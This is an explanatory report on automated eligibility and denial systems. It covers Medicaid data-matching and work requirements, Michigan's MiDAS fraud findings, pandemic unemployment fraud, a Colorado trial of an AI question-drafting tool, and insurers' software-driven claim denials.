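The software failed to approve these children, but it had not found any of them ineligible. Such a failure does no lasting harm if an official then opens the file and sees that the child qualifies. Here the next step was a form, so the failure caused wrongful denials on a large scale. It was also hard to spot from the totals because these cases looked the same as other cases of unreturned forms.

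Federal audits were poorly designed to catch wrongful denials and terminations. The main federal error measure counts only improper payments, and states with an error rate above 3 percent can face financial penalties, according to the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group for low-income patients. The group describes one other audit that looks for these errors, but it covers only 200 cases per state each year and carries no penalty. The risk of penalties therefore gives states a reason to ask for more paperwork.

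### Whom the databases miss

The people states can't renew from data are often those who would find a form hardest to deal with. Some have irregular earnings. A state that checks wage data between renewals may write to someone who worked extra shifts over the holidays, or moved from Walmart to Target, to ask for an explanation even though their income is still below the limit. If they don't answer, their coverage can end. The National Health Law Program also describes states that won't automatically renew people whose records show no income. These states ask for proof that the person has no income, which is hard to get for someone who has just lost a job or has no bank account.

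Some states have left people who qualify through age or disability out of automatic renewal. There is little reason to do so, because many of them live on a fixed Social Security payment that the state can easily confirm. The regulation requires states to try an automatic (ex parte) renewal for this group too if they have enough information, and lets them treat a disability as continuing until a review team finds otherwise. But these enrollees have weaker safeguards if the data check fails, because states may give them the pre-filled form, the 30 days to reply and the 90 days to put things right, but don't have to.

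Immigrants whose status hasn't changed can lose coverage when a state unnecessarily rechecks it at every renewal. Records can also fail to match for anyone who has changed their name and told only one agency. Where Medicaid counts a person's assets, some property searches match on first and last name alone, so an enrollee may have to prove that a house belongs to someone else with the same name. The National Health Law Program argues that such errors disproportionately affect immigrants and people of colour. It draws on its own casework and doesn't estimate how many people each practice affects.

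Some of these exclusions result from an agency's choices, not from a lack of data. In Pennsylvania, advocates discovered that caseworkers had to renew by hand anyone who received both Medicaid and SNAP food assistance, although a SNAP file should contain recent income information.

### Arkansas tests a work requirement

Income is easier to check than whether someone has worked enough hours. During President Trump's first term, CMS let 13 states make Medicaid depend on work for some adults, but because of lawsuits and a change of administration, only Arkansas and Georgia ever started. *Implementing Work Requirements on a National Scale* (Hinton and Rudowitz) reports that Arkansas, which began in 2018, cleared about two thirds of enrollees by matching data, so they didn't have to report anything. About 70 percent of the others didn't satisfy the requirement, and 18,000 people lost coverage.

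Together, those shares mean that about 23 percent of the people subject to the rule failed to satisfy it. Yet KFF estimates that 92 percent of Medicaid adults nationally either work or have circumstances that may qualify them for an exemption. If that held in Arkansas, at most about 8 percent should have failed, and roughly two thirds of those who failed would have worked or had grounds for an exemption. This is a rough guide, because the national figure includes people who work too few hours and people whose exemptions a state might not grant. But it suggests that the reporting system misclassified more people than it correctly identified as noncompliant.

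Many enrollees never knew about the rule. The state tried hard to reach people but couldn't contact many, and it later acknowledged that its policies had caused "confusion and uncertainty". Arkansas exempted medically frail people, but many struggled to claim the exemption. The Congressional Budget Office has found that a Medicaid work requirement would not meaningfully change how many enrollees work.

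### Work checks every six months

The 2025 federal budget law brings the requirement to 43 states and the District of Columbia. It applies to adults aged 19 to 64 in the group that gained Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, plus people in some similar state programmes, about 20 million in all. They must work, volunteer or train for at least 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children under 14, people who are medically frail and several other groups are exempt.

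CMS's June 2026 rule extends the state's duty to check data first. If an enrollee qualified last time by working 80 hours a month but the state now finds no record of those hours, it must also look for evidence that she is studying, volunteering, earning enough or exempt. It may ask her for information only if it finds none. The state can't refuse or end coverage based on a database without giving her a chance to dispute the data.

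The easiest people to clear will be employees with payroll records, students whose colleges report their enrolment, and people who already meet SNAP's work rules. TechTarget's *How are states preparing for Medicaid work requirements?* summarises a KFF survey of state officials, which found that nearly every state planned to add data sources. Officials in 32 states planned to use medical claims to identify frail people. That should work for someone in regular treatment, but someone who joined Medicaid last month or is too depressed to see a doctor may have no claims. Six states were also considering AI or similar innovations to help with the new requirements.

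Some activities that satisfy the law will leave hardly any record. A building superintendent who receives free rent instead of wages counts as working, and so does an unpaid intern. CMS concedes that records are unlikely to show the hours people spend looking after a relative or neighbour. Hinton and Rudowitz make the same point about gig work, and add that many low-income people work hours that vary from month to month.

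Anyone the state can't clear gets a notice and has 30 days to respond. Until the end of 2027, states may accept a person's own declaration, but from January 2028 they must generally ask for documents such as payslips when these are reasonably available. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, said "we don't like self-attesting" in an interview quoted in Cobb County Courier's *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). If no document exists, for example because someone cares for disabled parents at home, the state must accept other evidence. The proof required of frail people is in dispute. KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* lists an October 2026 ruling, in a case brought by Massachusetts, that eased the requirement.

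The law also requires states to renew most of this group every six months instead of every 12. CMS gives the example of David, whose coverage starts on 1 June 2027. His state begins each renewal about 90 days before coverage runs out, so his first one starts on 1 September, after only three months of coverage. If eligible people have a 10 percent chance of missing a form at each renewal, 10 percent of them lose coverage in a year with yearly renewals, and 19 percent with six-monthly renewals. The extra checks matter little to people whose eligibility the state can confirm from data every time. Indiana and New Hampshire plan to check work every quarter.

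The Congressional Budget Office expects the work requirement to save the federal government $326 billion over ten years, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at the Work Requirement Provisions*. Estimates of how many more people will lack insurance in 2034 range from 4.8 to 5.3 million. Wrongful denials save money just as correct ones do, so the savings don't measure how well the checks work.

### Nebraska's first results

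Nebraska started on 1 May 2026, eight months before the law required it to. The state cleared about 8 in 10 enrollees from databases, as CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid* reports. TechTarget's *Neb. Medicaid work requirements yield 7% coverage losses* gives KFF's breakdown of the results up to August:

| Result | 4,089 new applications | 7,280 renewals |
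|---|---|---|
| Met the requirement | 46% | 34% |
| Exempt | 39% | 57% |
| Refused or lost coverage | 14% | 7% |

The 7 percent were 533 people, and the state had found that only 43 of them didn't meet the requirement, according to Boston 25 News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people*. The other 490 lost coverage over paperwork. If the databases cleared 80 percent of the people renewing, about 1,460 had to respond, and more than a third of those lost coverage. That is a better result than Arkansas's, but Nebraska lets people claim an exemption by ticking a box, an option due to become much narrower in 2028.

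Jeremy Brunssen, the state's interim Medicaid director, said the results were what the agency had expected and that the vast majority of people were getting or keeping coverage. He blamed the procedural losses on the many ways to meet the rule or qualify for an exemption, which make eligibility under it harder to verify than income and household size. Some people who didn't respond may have decided they were ineligible, he said, while others may not have known how to reply. Fewer than a quarter of the enrollees subject to the rule had gone through a check by that point.

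Even people who qualify can have trouble finding out whether they are covered. Chalandria James, a community health worker in Omaha, tried to renew in July and heard nothing despite repeated calls. She cancelled an appointment to check her blood pressure because she didn't know whether she still had coverage. In September she spent several hours at a state office and learned that she was still covered and was exempt because she had a child under 14. Health centres report that callers to the agency's helpline have waited up to two hours.

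On 13 November 2026, CMS told states that they could wait until July 2027 before denying or ending anyone's coverage under the work requirement. States had until 11 December to decide whether to enforce it from January. Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, wanted to repeal it before it took full effect. States that take the extra time must still run the checks and send the notices. They could therefore phone a random sample of the people who don't reply, while those people are still covered, and ask about their work and health. The answers would show how many eligible people the paperwork would have removed.

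## US unemployment insurance: automatic fraud findings and fast pandemic approvals

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan treated people who didn't return a form much more harshly than Medicaid does. Its unemployment software treated a failure to respond as proof of fraud, and the state demanded several times the disputed sum and seized tax refunds to collect it. During the pandemic, US states made the opposite mistake and paid billions of dollars on false claims, many of them filed in stolen names.

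### How a state decides a claim

The state checks a new claimant's earnings and why she left her job, as in Dora Pell's case. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that a disputed claim can take weeks because the adjudicator sends questions to the claimant, the employer or both and waits for answers. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge.

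Approved claimants have to keep showing that they are eligible. In Michigan, they do this by answering questions every two weeks, by phone or online. If a claimant gets something wrong, the state may overpay her, but the overpayment counts as fraud only if she intentionally misled the agency or hid something important. Finding fraud therefore requires judging what she knew and meant, and Michigan used software to make that judgment.

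### How the software found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. The fullest account of how it worked is in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants. MiDAS compared each person's benefits with the wages that employers had reported. Employers report wages by the quarter, so the agency asked them to break the total into 13 weekly amounts. If an employer didn't, MiDAS spread the total evenly across the quarter.

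Suppose a Michigan worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, before her warehouse closed her shift, and then drew $300 a week in benefits for the other eight weeks. MiDAS spreads her wages evenly across the quarter, at $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. It flags $2,400 of benefits that she was entitled to.

In one plaintiff's file, the agency listed her wages as $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. She later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the method but does not prove that it produced a wrong result for her.

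After flagging a claimant, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire with two questions: whether she had intentionally given false information, and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. MiDAS could not determine what she had intended. If she chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or certified the claim for her, it found her guilty of fraud even if she had denied any intent to mislead.

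Many people never answered. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used the post. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. The US Department of Labor found that most of the fraud findings it reviewed came about this way.

Claimants could fail to reply for innocent reasons. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming and had little reason to check their online accounts. It emailed paperless claimants to say that they had correspondence, without mentioning fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency did not update its records, and MiDAS kept sending letters to the same addresses. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a companion ruling by the same court, notes that the agency had also removed the questionnaire's warning that failing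 to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

### Penalties and collection

MiDAS issued its findings in two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and often different case numbers. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The other accused the claimant of intentionally misleading the agency but gave no reason. That notice also ended any benefits she was receiving and cancelled the wages her claim was based on, so she could not use them to qualify again.

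The notices came with a list of the sums Dora owed. The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times the overpayment for amounts of $500 or more, with interest of 1 percent a month. Dora would owe $2,400 plus a penalty of $9,600. She would have 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If she did nothing, MiDAS would send a demand for payment and then have her tax refunds intercepted. If that did not cover the debt, the agency would take money from her wages.

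The agency had wanted more fraud findings. Its consultants, CSG Government Solutions, advised it to change a culture in which staff hesitated to accuse claimants because they thought the consequences were too harsh. CSG proposed only partial automation, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. But an examiner who disagreed with MiDAS would need a manager's approval.

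That would have been a form of recommended refusal, with an extra obstacle to clearing the claimant. An agency that wants its reviewers to think independently should instead ask for a second signature before accusing a claimant of fraud.

### What the state found when it checked

Claimants sued over the system in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. It then reviewed its decisions from October 2013 onwards. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for cases in which the claimant had not appealed:

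| How the agency had handled the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The better-known figure of 93 percent, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), dates from before the state had reviewed every case. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases at that point, according to the Associated Press (2017). The table counts cases, and some people had more than one. The cases in the table and another 4,955 that had gone through appeals together involved 49,910 people.

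A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency explained that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't due but had not intended to commit fraud. The state was wrong to call these people dishonest and multiply their debt. Others, like Dora, owed nothing because they had earned the wages in weeks when they weren't claiming. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

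### Why 85 percent against 44 percent is not an experiment

The reversal rate was roughly half as high when a person was involved, but the person may not account for the whole difference. Nobody assigned cases at random to the computer or an investigator, and the two groups probably differed a great deal. The reviewers overturned every fraud finding that rested on a failure to respond, whether or not the claimant had done anything wrong. If the computer-resolved group contained more unreturned questionnaires, as seems likely, that alone would have raised its reversal rate.

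When staff decided a case, they applied the same "logic trees" as MiDAS, which led from a missing reply straight to a finding of fraud. An employee following those steps would reach the same result as the system, so having a person decide did not necessarily add independent judgment.

It is also unclear which cases a person decided. Early in 2017, the state described about 22,000 cases as decided solely by computer, and by August the figure was 40,195. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency estimated that only about 14.8 percent of its fraud decisions, or roughly 10,000, might have been automatic as the 2015 lawsuit used the term. A staff member could become involved in a case just by recording that no reply had arrived.

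It was hard to tell afterwards from the plaintiffs' files whether a person or the system had made a fraud finding. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against one woman, but the system's log listed the final steps under "batch", its label for automatic changes. Those steps took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In another case, a claims examiner swore that he had made the decision himself and that his manager had approved it, and the log was mostly consistent with his account. An agency that relies on human review should therefore record the reviewer's name, what they read and why they reached their decision.

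Despite these problems, the review is strong evidence against letting software make such findings. When the agency reviewed the accusations that the computer had resolved, it reversed most of them, and the errors included tens of thousands of fraud findings that nobody had adequately established. The 44 percent reversal rate in the other cases is nearly as important, because an investigator had been involved in them.

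Staff and software relying on the same evidence helps explain why. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency overturned 6,872. In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages across the weeks. An investigator who sees $500 of earnings for every week in Dora's file has the same false evidence as the software. To clear her, the investigator has to ask the warehouse which weeks she worked.

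Automating only approvals would have prevented the default findings, because MiDAS would have had to pass every flagged case to a person. But it would not have corrected the wage figures. A rule that only a person may refuse a claim therefore needs to require that person to check the evidence behind the flag, particularly any figure the agency has estimated.

### Bauserman and the limits of compensation

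Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the agency told him he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency concluded that he had been eligible, and it later returned his money. By then he had filed a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

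In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that people can claim damages when the state violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The state argued that claimants could not sue it for damages because unemployment law already gave them other remedies. The majority found that an appeal over benefits was not adequate, because the plaintiffs were complaining that the state had taken their property without fair procedure. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages.

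The court held that the plaintiffs could recover damages if they proved their allegations, but it did not decide whether MiDAS had violated the constitution. The state settled three months later for $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

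About 3,200 people shared the settlement (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said everyone would get back more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation. But tens of thousands of people had faced fraud findings, and Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone wrongly accused would qualify, because the settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money on or after a certain date.

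The separate federal case went worse for claimants. The district court found strong evidence that MiDAS had failed to provide basic due process, but it refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of the whole group because the faults had affected people differently. For example, some had received confusing notices and others had received none. The remaining plaintiffs lost against two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), where the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

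The Associated Press reported in 2017 that Michigan had since changed the law so that the agency can no longer find a claimant guilty of fraud without human verification. The shared wage error suggests that the value of this verification depends on what the agency requires staff to check.

### Paying on the claimant's word

In March 2020, Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people, gig workers and others not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance. At first, claimants certified their own eligibility and did not have to prove that they had worked. This leniency was reasonable because a self-employed hairdresser, for example, had no employer to confirm that her work had stopped, and she needed money straight away. Magesh and colleagues note that 46 million Americans relied on unemployment benefits in the first year of the pandemic. At the end of 2020, Congress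 began to require documents and stricter identity checks.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated that fraud had taken $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The figure of about $100 billion cited earlier is the low end of that range. The estimate covers every unemployment programme and is extrapolated from samples of claims, because states had formally established only a small part of the total. It depends on telling fraud from honest mistakes, which Michigan's review showed to be difficult.

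Organised fraud makes automatic approval riskier than the worked example suggests. In that example, the software approved 5 percent of 3,000 ineligible claims, or 150. Suppose a gang submits 40 claims in stolen names, each with slightly different answers, and the software approves two. The gang can then copy those two sets of answers into 2,000 more claims, and the software will approve nearly all of them. Wrongful approvals rise from 150 to more than 2,000, even though the software's error rate on ordinary claims has not changed.

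Adjudicators also make mistakes, but their mistakes vary, so a gang can't count on 2,000 copies of a claim succeeding. Software's consistency is normally an advantage, but here the gang exploits it. Random audits of approvals would reveal the pattern, but only after the state had started paying. The agency therefore needs a way to withdraw automatic approval from a suspicious type of claim within hours. It can do this without refusing anyone by sending those claims to staff.

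### Identity checks and automatic approval are separate problems

Much pandemic fraud would have succeeded even if a person had approved every claim. A thief who has a worker's name, Social Security number and work history can submit a convincing application. An adjudicator who reads it will conclude that the worker is eligible, which may well be true, but can't tell from the file that somebody else sent it. Officials also had little to compare with claimants' statements when claimants only had to certify that they had been self-employed.

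Automatic approval is safer when it relies on evidence that the claimant doesn't control. In ordinary unemployment insurance, the employer can contradict the claimant. New Zealand receives accident claims through a doctor or physiotherapist, and Canada can check its own records for an applicant's previous visas. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance began without any comparable check for most applicants. Its losses are a strong argument against automatically paying claims that only the claimant supports, but a weaker one against automatically paying someone whose identity has been verified and whose employer confirms the layoff.

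Preventing some wrongful payments required better data checks rather than more adjudicators. Bridge Michigan reported that a state audit had found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes. Someone reading an application would have no reason to suspect that the applicant was dead, whereas software can check death records in seconds. When it finds a match, the state should still phone before it stops paying, because the record may belong to someone else with a similar name.

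Honest claimants can also end up owing money after a fast approval. In July 2021, Bridge Michigan reported that 648,000 people might have to repay benefits after the state changed its rules. An agency that expects its rules to change should say so when it approves a claim.

### Stopping payments to catch thieves

States that had paid too easily then had to decide how to handle suspicious claims. Around the start of 2021, California stopped payments on a large number of claims after screening them for fraud. Many were legitimate, but those claimants had to prove their identity before payments resumed.

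Michigan also built up a large backlog. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by a think tank, a state audit covering January 2020 to December 2022 found that the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations at the end of that period. It had made no payments related to nearly 80 percent of them. Some of these claims surely came from criminals, but judging the policy depends on how many came from eligible people, which the audit's figure does not show.

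A claimant under investigation may be worse off than one whose claim the state has refused. A refusal comes with reasons and a right to appeal, but a claimant under investigation may have no decision to appeal. Stopping payments is an adverse decision as defined here, so under one-sided automation software could flag a claim, but only a person could suspend it.

Sending denials to a person would let thieves keep collecting money until someone reviewed their files. That is a serious problem when hundreds of thousands of claims arrive, but human review on this scale is possible. At 15 minutes each, 800,000 files would take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people. The audit recorded 300,000 fraud referrals in Michigan, of which the agency had closed 99.9 percent after manual review. But many investigations would take much longer than 15 minutes, and a year is far too long for someone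 without an income to wait.

As a compromise, software could hold a payment for a few days while the claimant confirms her identity, at a post office if she can't do it online. Once she did, payments would resume unless a person found a specific reason to stop them. This would do little against someone who lies about their own work history, but it would distinguish Dora from a thief using her name. It would also limit how long a false alarm could do harm.

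Appeals are a poor substitute for such a limit. In Michigan, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. The agency pointed out that people often present new facts at a hearing. But if those facts would have changed the original decision, it would have been better to ask for them before the claimant lost her benefits.

### Colorado tests whether AI can speed up human review

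Magesh and colleagues ran an experiment in Colorado aimed at asking better questions earlier. With the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor, they built an AI tool for fact-finding, the stage at which adjudicators question claimants and employers. When they watched adjudicators at work, they found this stage slow and tedious. Many adjudicators copied questions from their own spreadsheets into each case and edited them.

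The tool read the claimant's and employer's accounts and suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation that someone had slept on a night shift. The adjudicator chose topics or typed instructions, and the tool drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. It did not recommend whether to pay the claim. The claims data had to stay within the agency's systems, so the researchers adapted a small open model they could run there. A stronger model might do better, but an agency with the same privacy rules could not simply send its claims to an outside company.

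Eight adjudicators tested the tool on a sample of 200 old claims, all from people recorded as having quit. They worked one week with the tool and one week without it, back to back, in an order the researchers chose at random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared the resulting questions in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

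All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved them time. On average, they finished their questions just 4 seconds sooner with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers did not clearly prefer the questions written with the tool. When adjudicators followed up on a claim, they asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it, which means slightly more work for the people who have to answer.

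In 54 percent of comparisons, reviewers preferred the tool's unedited questions to those the state had originally sent, and in 31 percent they preferred the originals. Adjudicators working without the tool did just as well. Reviewers preferred their questions to the originals in 56 percent of comparisons and the originals in 26 percent. Without this control group, an agency that compared the tool only with its old files could have credited AI with an improvement that came from something else about the trial.

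Magesh and colleagues suggest several explanations. The adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, since the agency did not choose them at random. They had no backlog to clear, and the test software put the relevant information in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew others would assess their work.

Some results were more hopeful. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them notice new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with it. Without the tool, they had written weaker questions than their colleagues, so it might help new staff or make decisions more consistent. With only two people in the group, this is more a reason to run another trial than a finding to act on. There was also little sign of automation bias. Adjudicators used the tool's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time, and reviewers preferred the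 edited versions to the tool's own.

That editing took time, however. The tool seemed to speed up some claims that were already quick, such as those that needed no further questions. On complicated claims, adjudicators saved time on drafting but then spent it correcting the draft. Under one-sided automation, the software would already have approved many of the quick claims, leaving adjudicators with the kind on which the tool saved little time. An agency should therefore not cut its review staff expecting AI to make up for the loss.

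The trial measured only the drafting of questions. Better questions might still shorten a case by avoiding a second round of letters, or prevent a wrongful denial by revealing that a claimant had left work to care for a sick parent. Magesh and colleagues recommend that future studies measure the number of rounds, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals. A group of adjudicators with no AI but fewer cases and a better screen would also be worth including, because the control group's results suggest that those changes might help more.

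## US health insurers: doctors who sign denials prepared by software

US health insurers handled approvals and refusals differently long before they used AI. A clerk, a nurse or a computer may approve a request, but in many states a doctor must review any refusal on medical grounds. Unlike most of the agencies described so far, the insurers that employ these doctors can profit from refusals.

Insurers review care at three points. Prior authorization happens before treatment, when the insurer decides whether to pay. Concurrent review happens during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, when the insurer decides whether to keep paying. Claims review happens after treatment, when the bill arrives. A patient may go without treatment if the insurer refuses beforehand, and may be left with a bill if it refuses afterwards.

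In the traditional review process described by ProPublica, staff enter the claim, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, makes the decision. Former executives said that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many tests cost less than that, so it was often cheaper to pay for them. The cost of a proper review therefore unintentionally protected patients from having small claims refused.

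### Cigna's refusals in batches

Cigna found a way to refuse small claims without paying for a review. In 2010 it hired Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who had advised insurers on saving money. His team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. Cigna called the list PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

Cigna's software compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If they match, Cigna pays automatically, a ProPublica reporter told OPB. If they don't, the claim joins a batch for a medical director to deny with an electronic signature. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records, and one said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

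Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 denials prepared by software over two months in 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, equivalent to about 75 doctors working full time for two months. One medical director signed 121,000 denials in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

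PxDx is formally one-sided automation, because software approves claims and a doctor signs every refusal. In practice, it resembles the agency in the worked example whose reviewer reversed only 5 percent of the software's refusals. Cigna's doctors may have reversed an even smaller share, but the records count only refusals, so they don't show whether anyone ever removed a claim from a batch.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these refusals. His own doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

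Cigna objected that ProPublica's reporting was biased and incomplete. It said it had created PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster, and that the system denies nobody care because the review takes place after treatment. According to OPB, it also said a refusal should not cost patients extra if they use providers in its network. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

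Faster payment is a real benefit, but only for claims that Cigna previously reviewed. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying every claim for the test without review, so the list could not speed up many approvals. Cigna added the test after estimating that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Automation reduced wrongful denials in the worked example because staff had previously reviewed every claim, but it can only increase them when an insurer has been paying every claim.

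Muney argued that the list identified care that was unnecessary or even harmful, and that fully reviewing each refusal would mean hiring many more doctors. He may be right about most of the refusals, and ProPublica's figures on how fast the doctors signed don't measure how often they were wrong. But a doctor who signs without seeing the patient's records can't tell which refusals are mistaken.

The dispute is still in court. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

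### Emergency claims judged by diagnosis code

UMR, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary, handles claims for employers that pay for their workers' healthcare themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor accused it of judging emergency-room claims on diagnosis codes alone. According to BenefitsPRO (2023), UMR compared each code with two lists, "True ER" and "Sudden and Severe".

The legal test is whether a prudent layperson, meaning a sensible person without medical training, would have thought the situation was an emergency. Suppose a man wakes at night with chest pain and fears a heart attack. The hospital finds acid reflux and puts that code on the bill. The code correctly records what was wrong with him, but it doesn't show why he went to hospital. A doctor who saw only the code could not correct a mistaken denial, however long they looked at it. Michigan's fraud investigators had a similar problem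 when they worked from the same averaged wages as the software.

The Department of Labor also alleged that UMR refused nearly all claims for urine drug tests without checking whether they were medically necessary. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*, the original complaint alleged that UMR had "applied no standard and simply denied all the claims". The settlement required UMR to repay patients' out-of-pocket costs. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025) reports that a court approved the settlement in March 2025 and that UMR promised not to use the disputed procedures again. UnitedHealth Group said the case concerned processes it no longer used.

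### Predicting how long a patient will need care

The best-known dispute over insurers' software concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. In 2020, UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care, the rehabilitation or nursing that many patients need after they leave hospital. One of its tools, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility and where they will go next.

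UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process very close to one-sided automation, except that a person handles the first stage. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, can approve care but can't deny it. If the coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, a medical director reviews the patient's information and decides. The company says its medical directors do not rely on nH Predict.

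The tool can still influence when coverage ends, because coordinators use it to help set the date of the next review. Suppose it predicts a 17-day stay for a woman recovering from a broken hip. Her coordinator reviews her case on day 17 and, unsure whether she still needs daily nursing, sends it to a medical director. If the tool had predicted 25 days, perhaps nobody would have questioned her stay until day 25. Even if the medical director never sees the prediction, it has helped determine when she could be denied coverage.

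*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom the tool projected a stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. That timing is consistent with either copying the prediction or scheduling a genuine review for that day.

A staff target would be harder to defend. The health news site STAT reported that managers wanted clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. That is a margin of about four hours for a projected stay of 16.6 days. The target may have applied to the average across many patients, allowing exceptions. But it would still give a coordinator a reason to refer a patient whose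 stay was exceeding the projection to the medical director, even if the director never saw the projection. UnitedHealth has said the tool is only a guide.

Staffing at naviHealth looks very different from that of Cigna's PxDx. In early 2026 the company employed about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, refused roughly 74,500 requests for admission to post-acute facilities in 2022. At that volume, each of today's medical directors would sign fewer than three refusals per working day. This rate doesn't show how carefully they review each case, because they have other work, including ongoing stays and cases from other insurers. But it would not force them to sign in batches, so the main question is whether the software and managers' targets influence which cases they see and how they judge them.

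### Denial rates before and after naviHealth

The Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The pages included figures that Medicare does not require insurers to report on prior authorization for post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7 percent of requests for this care in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022, while its refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. The figures count initial refusals, some of which the insurers later reversed.

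| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

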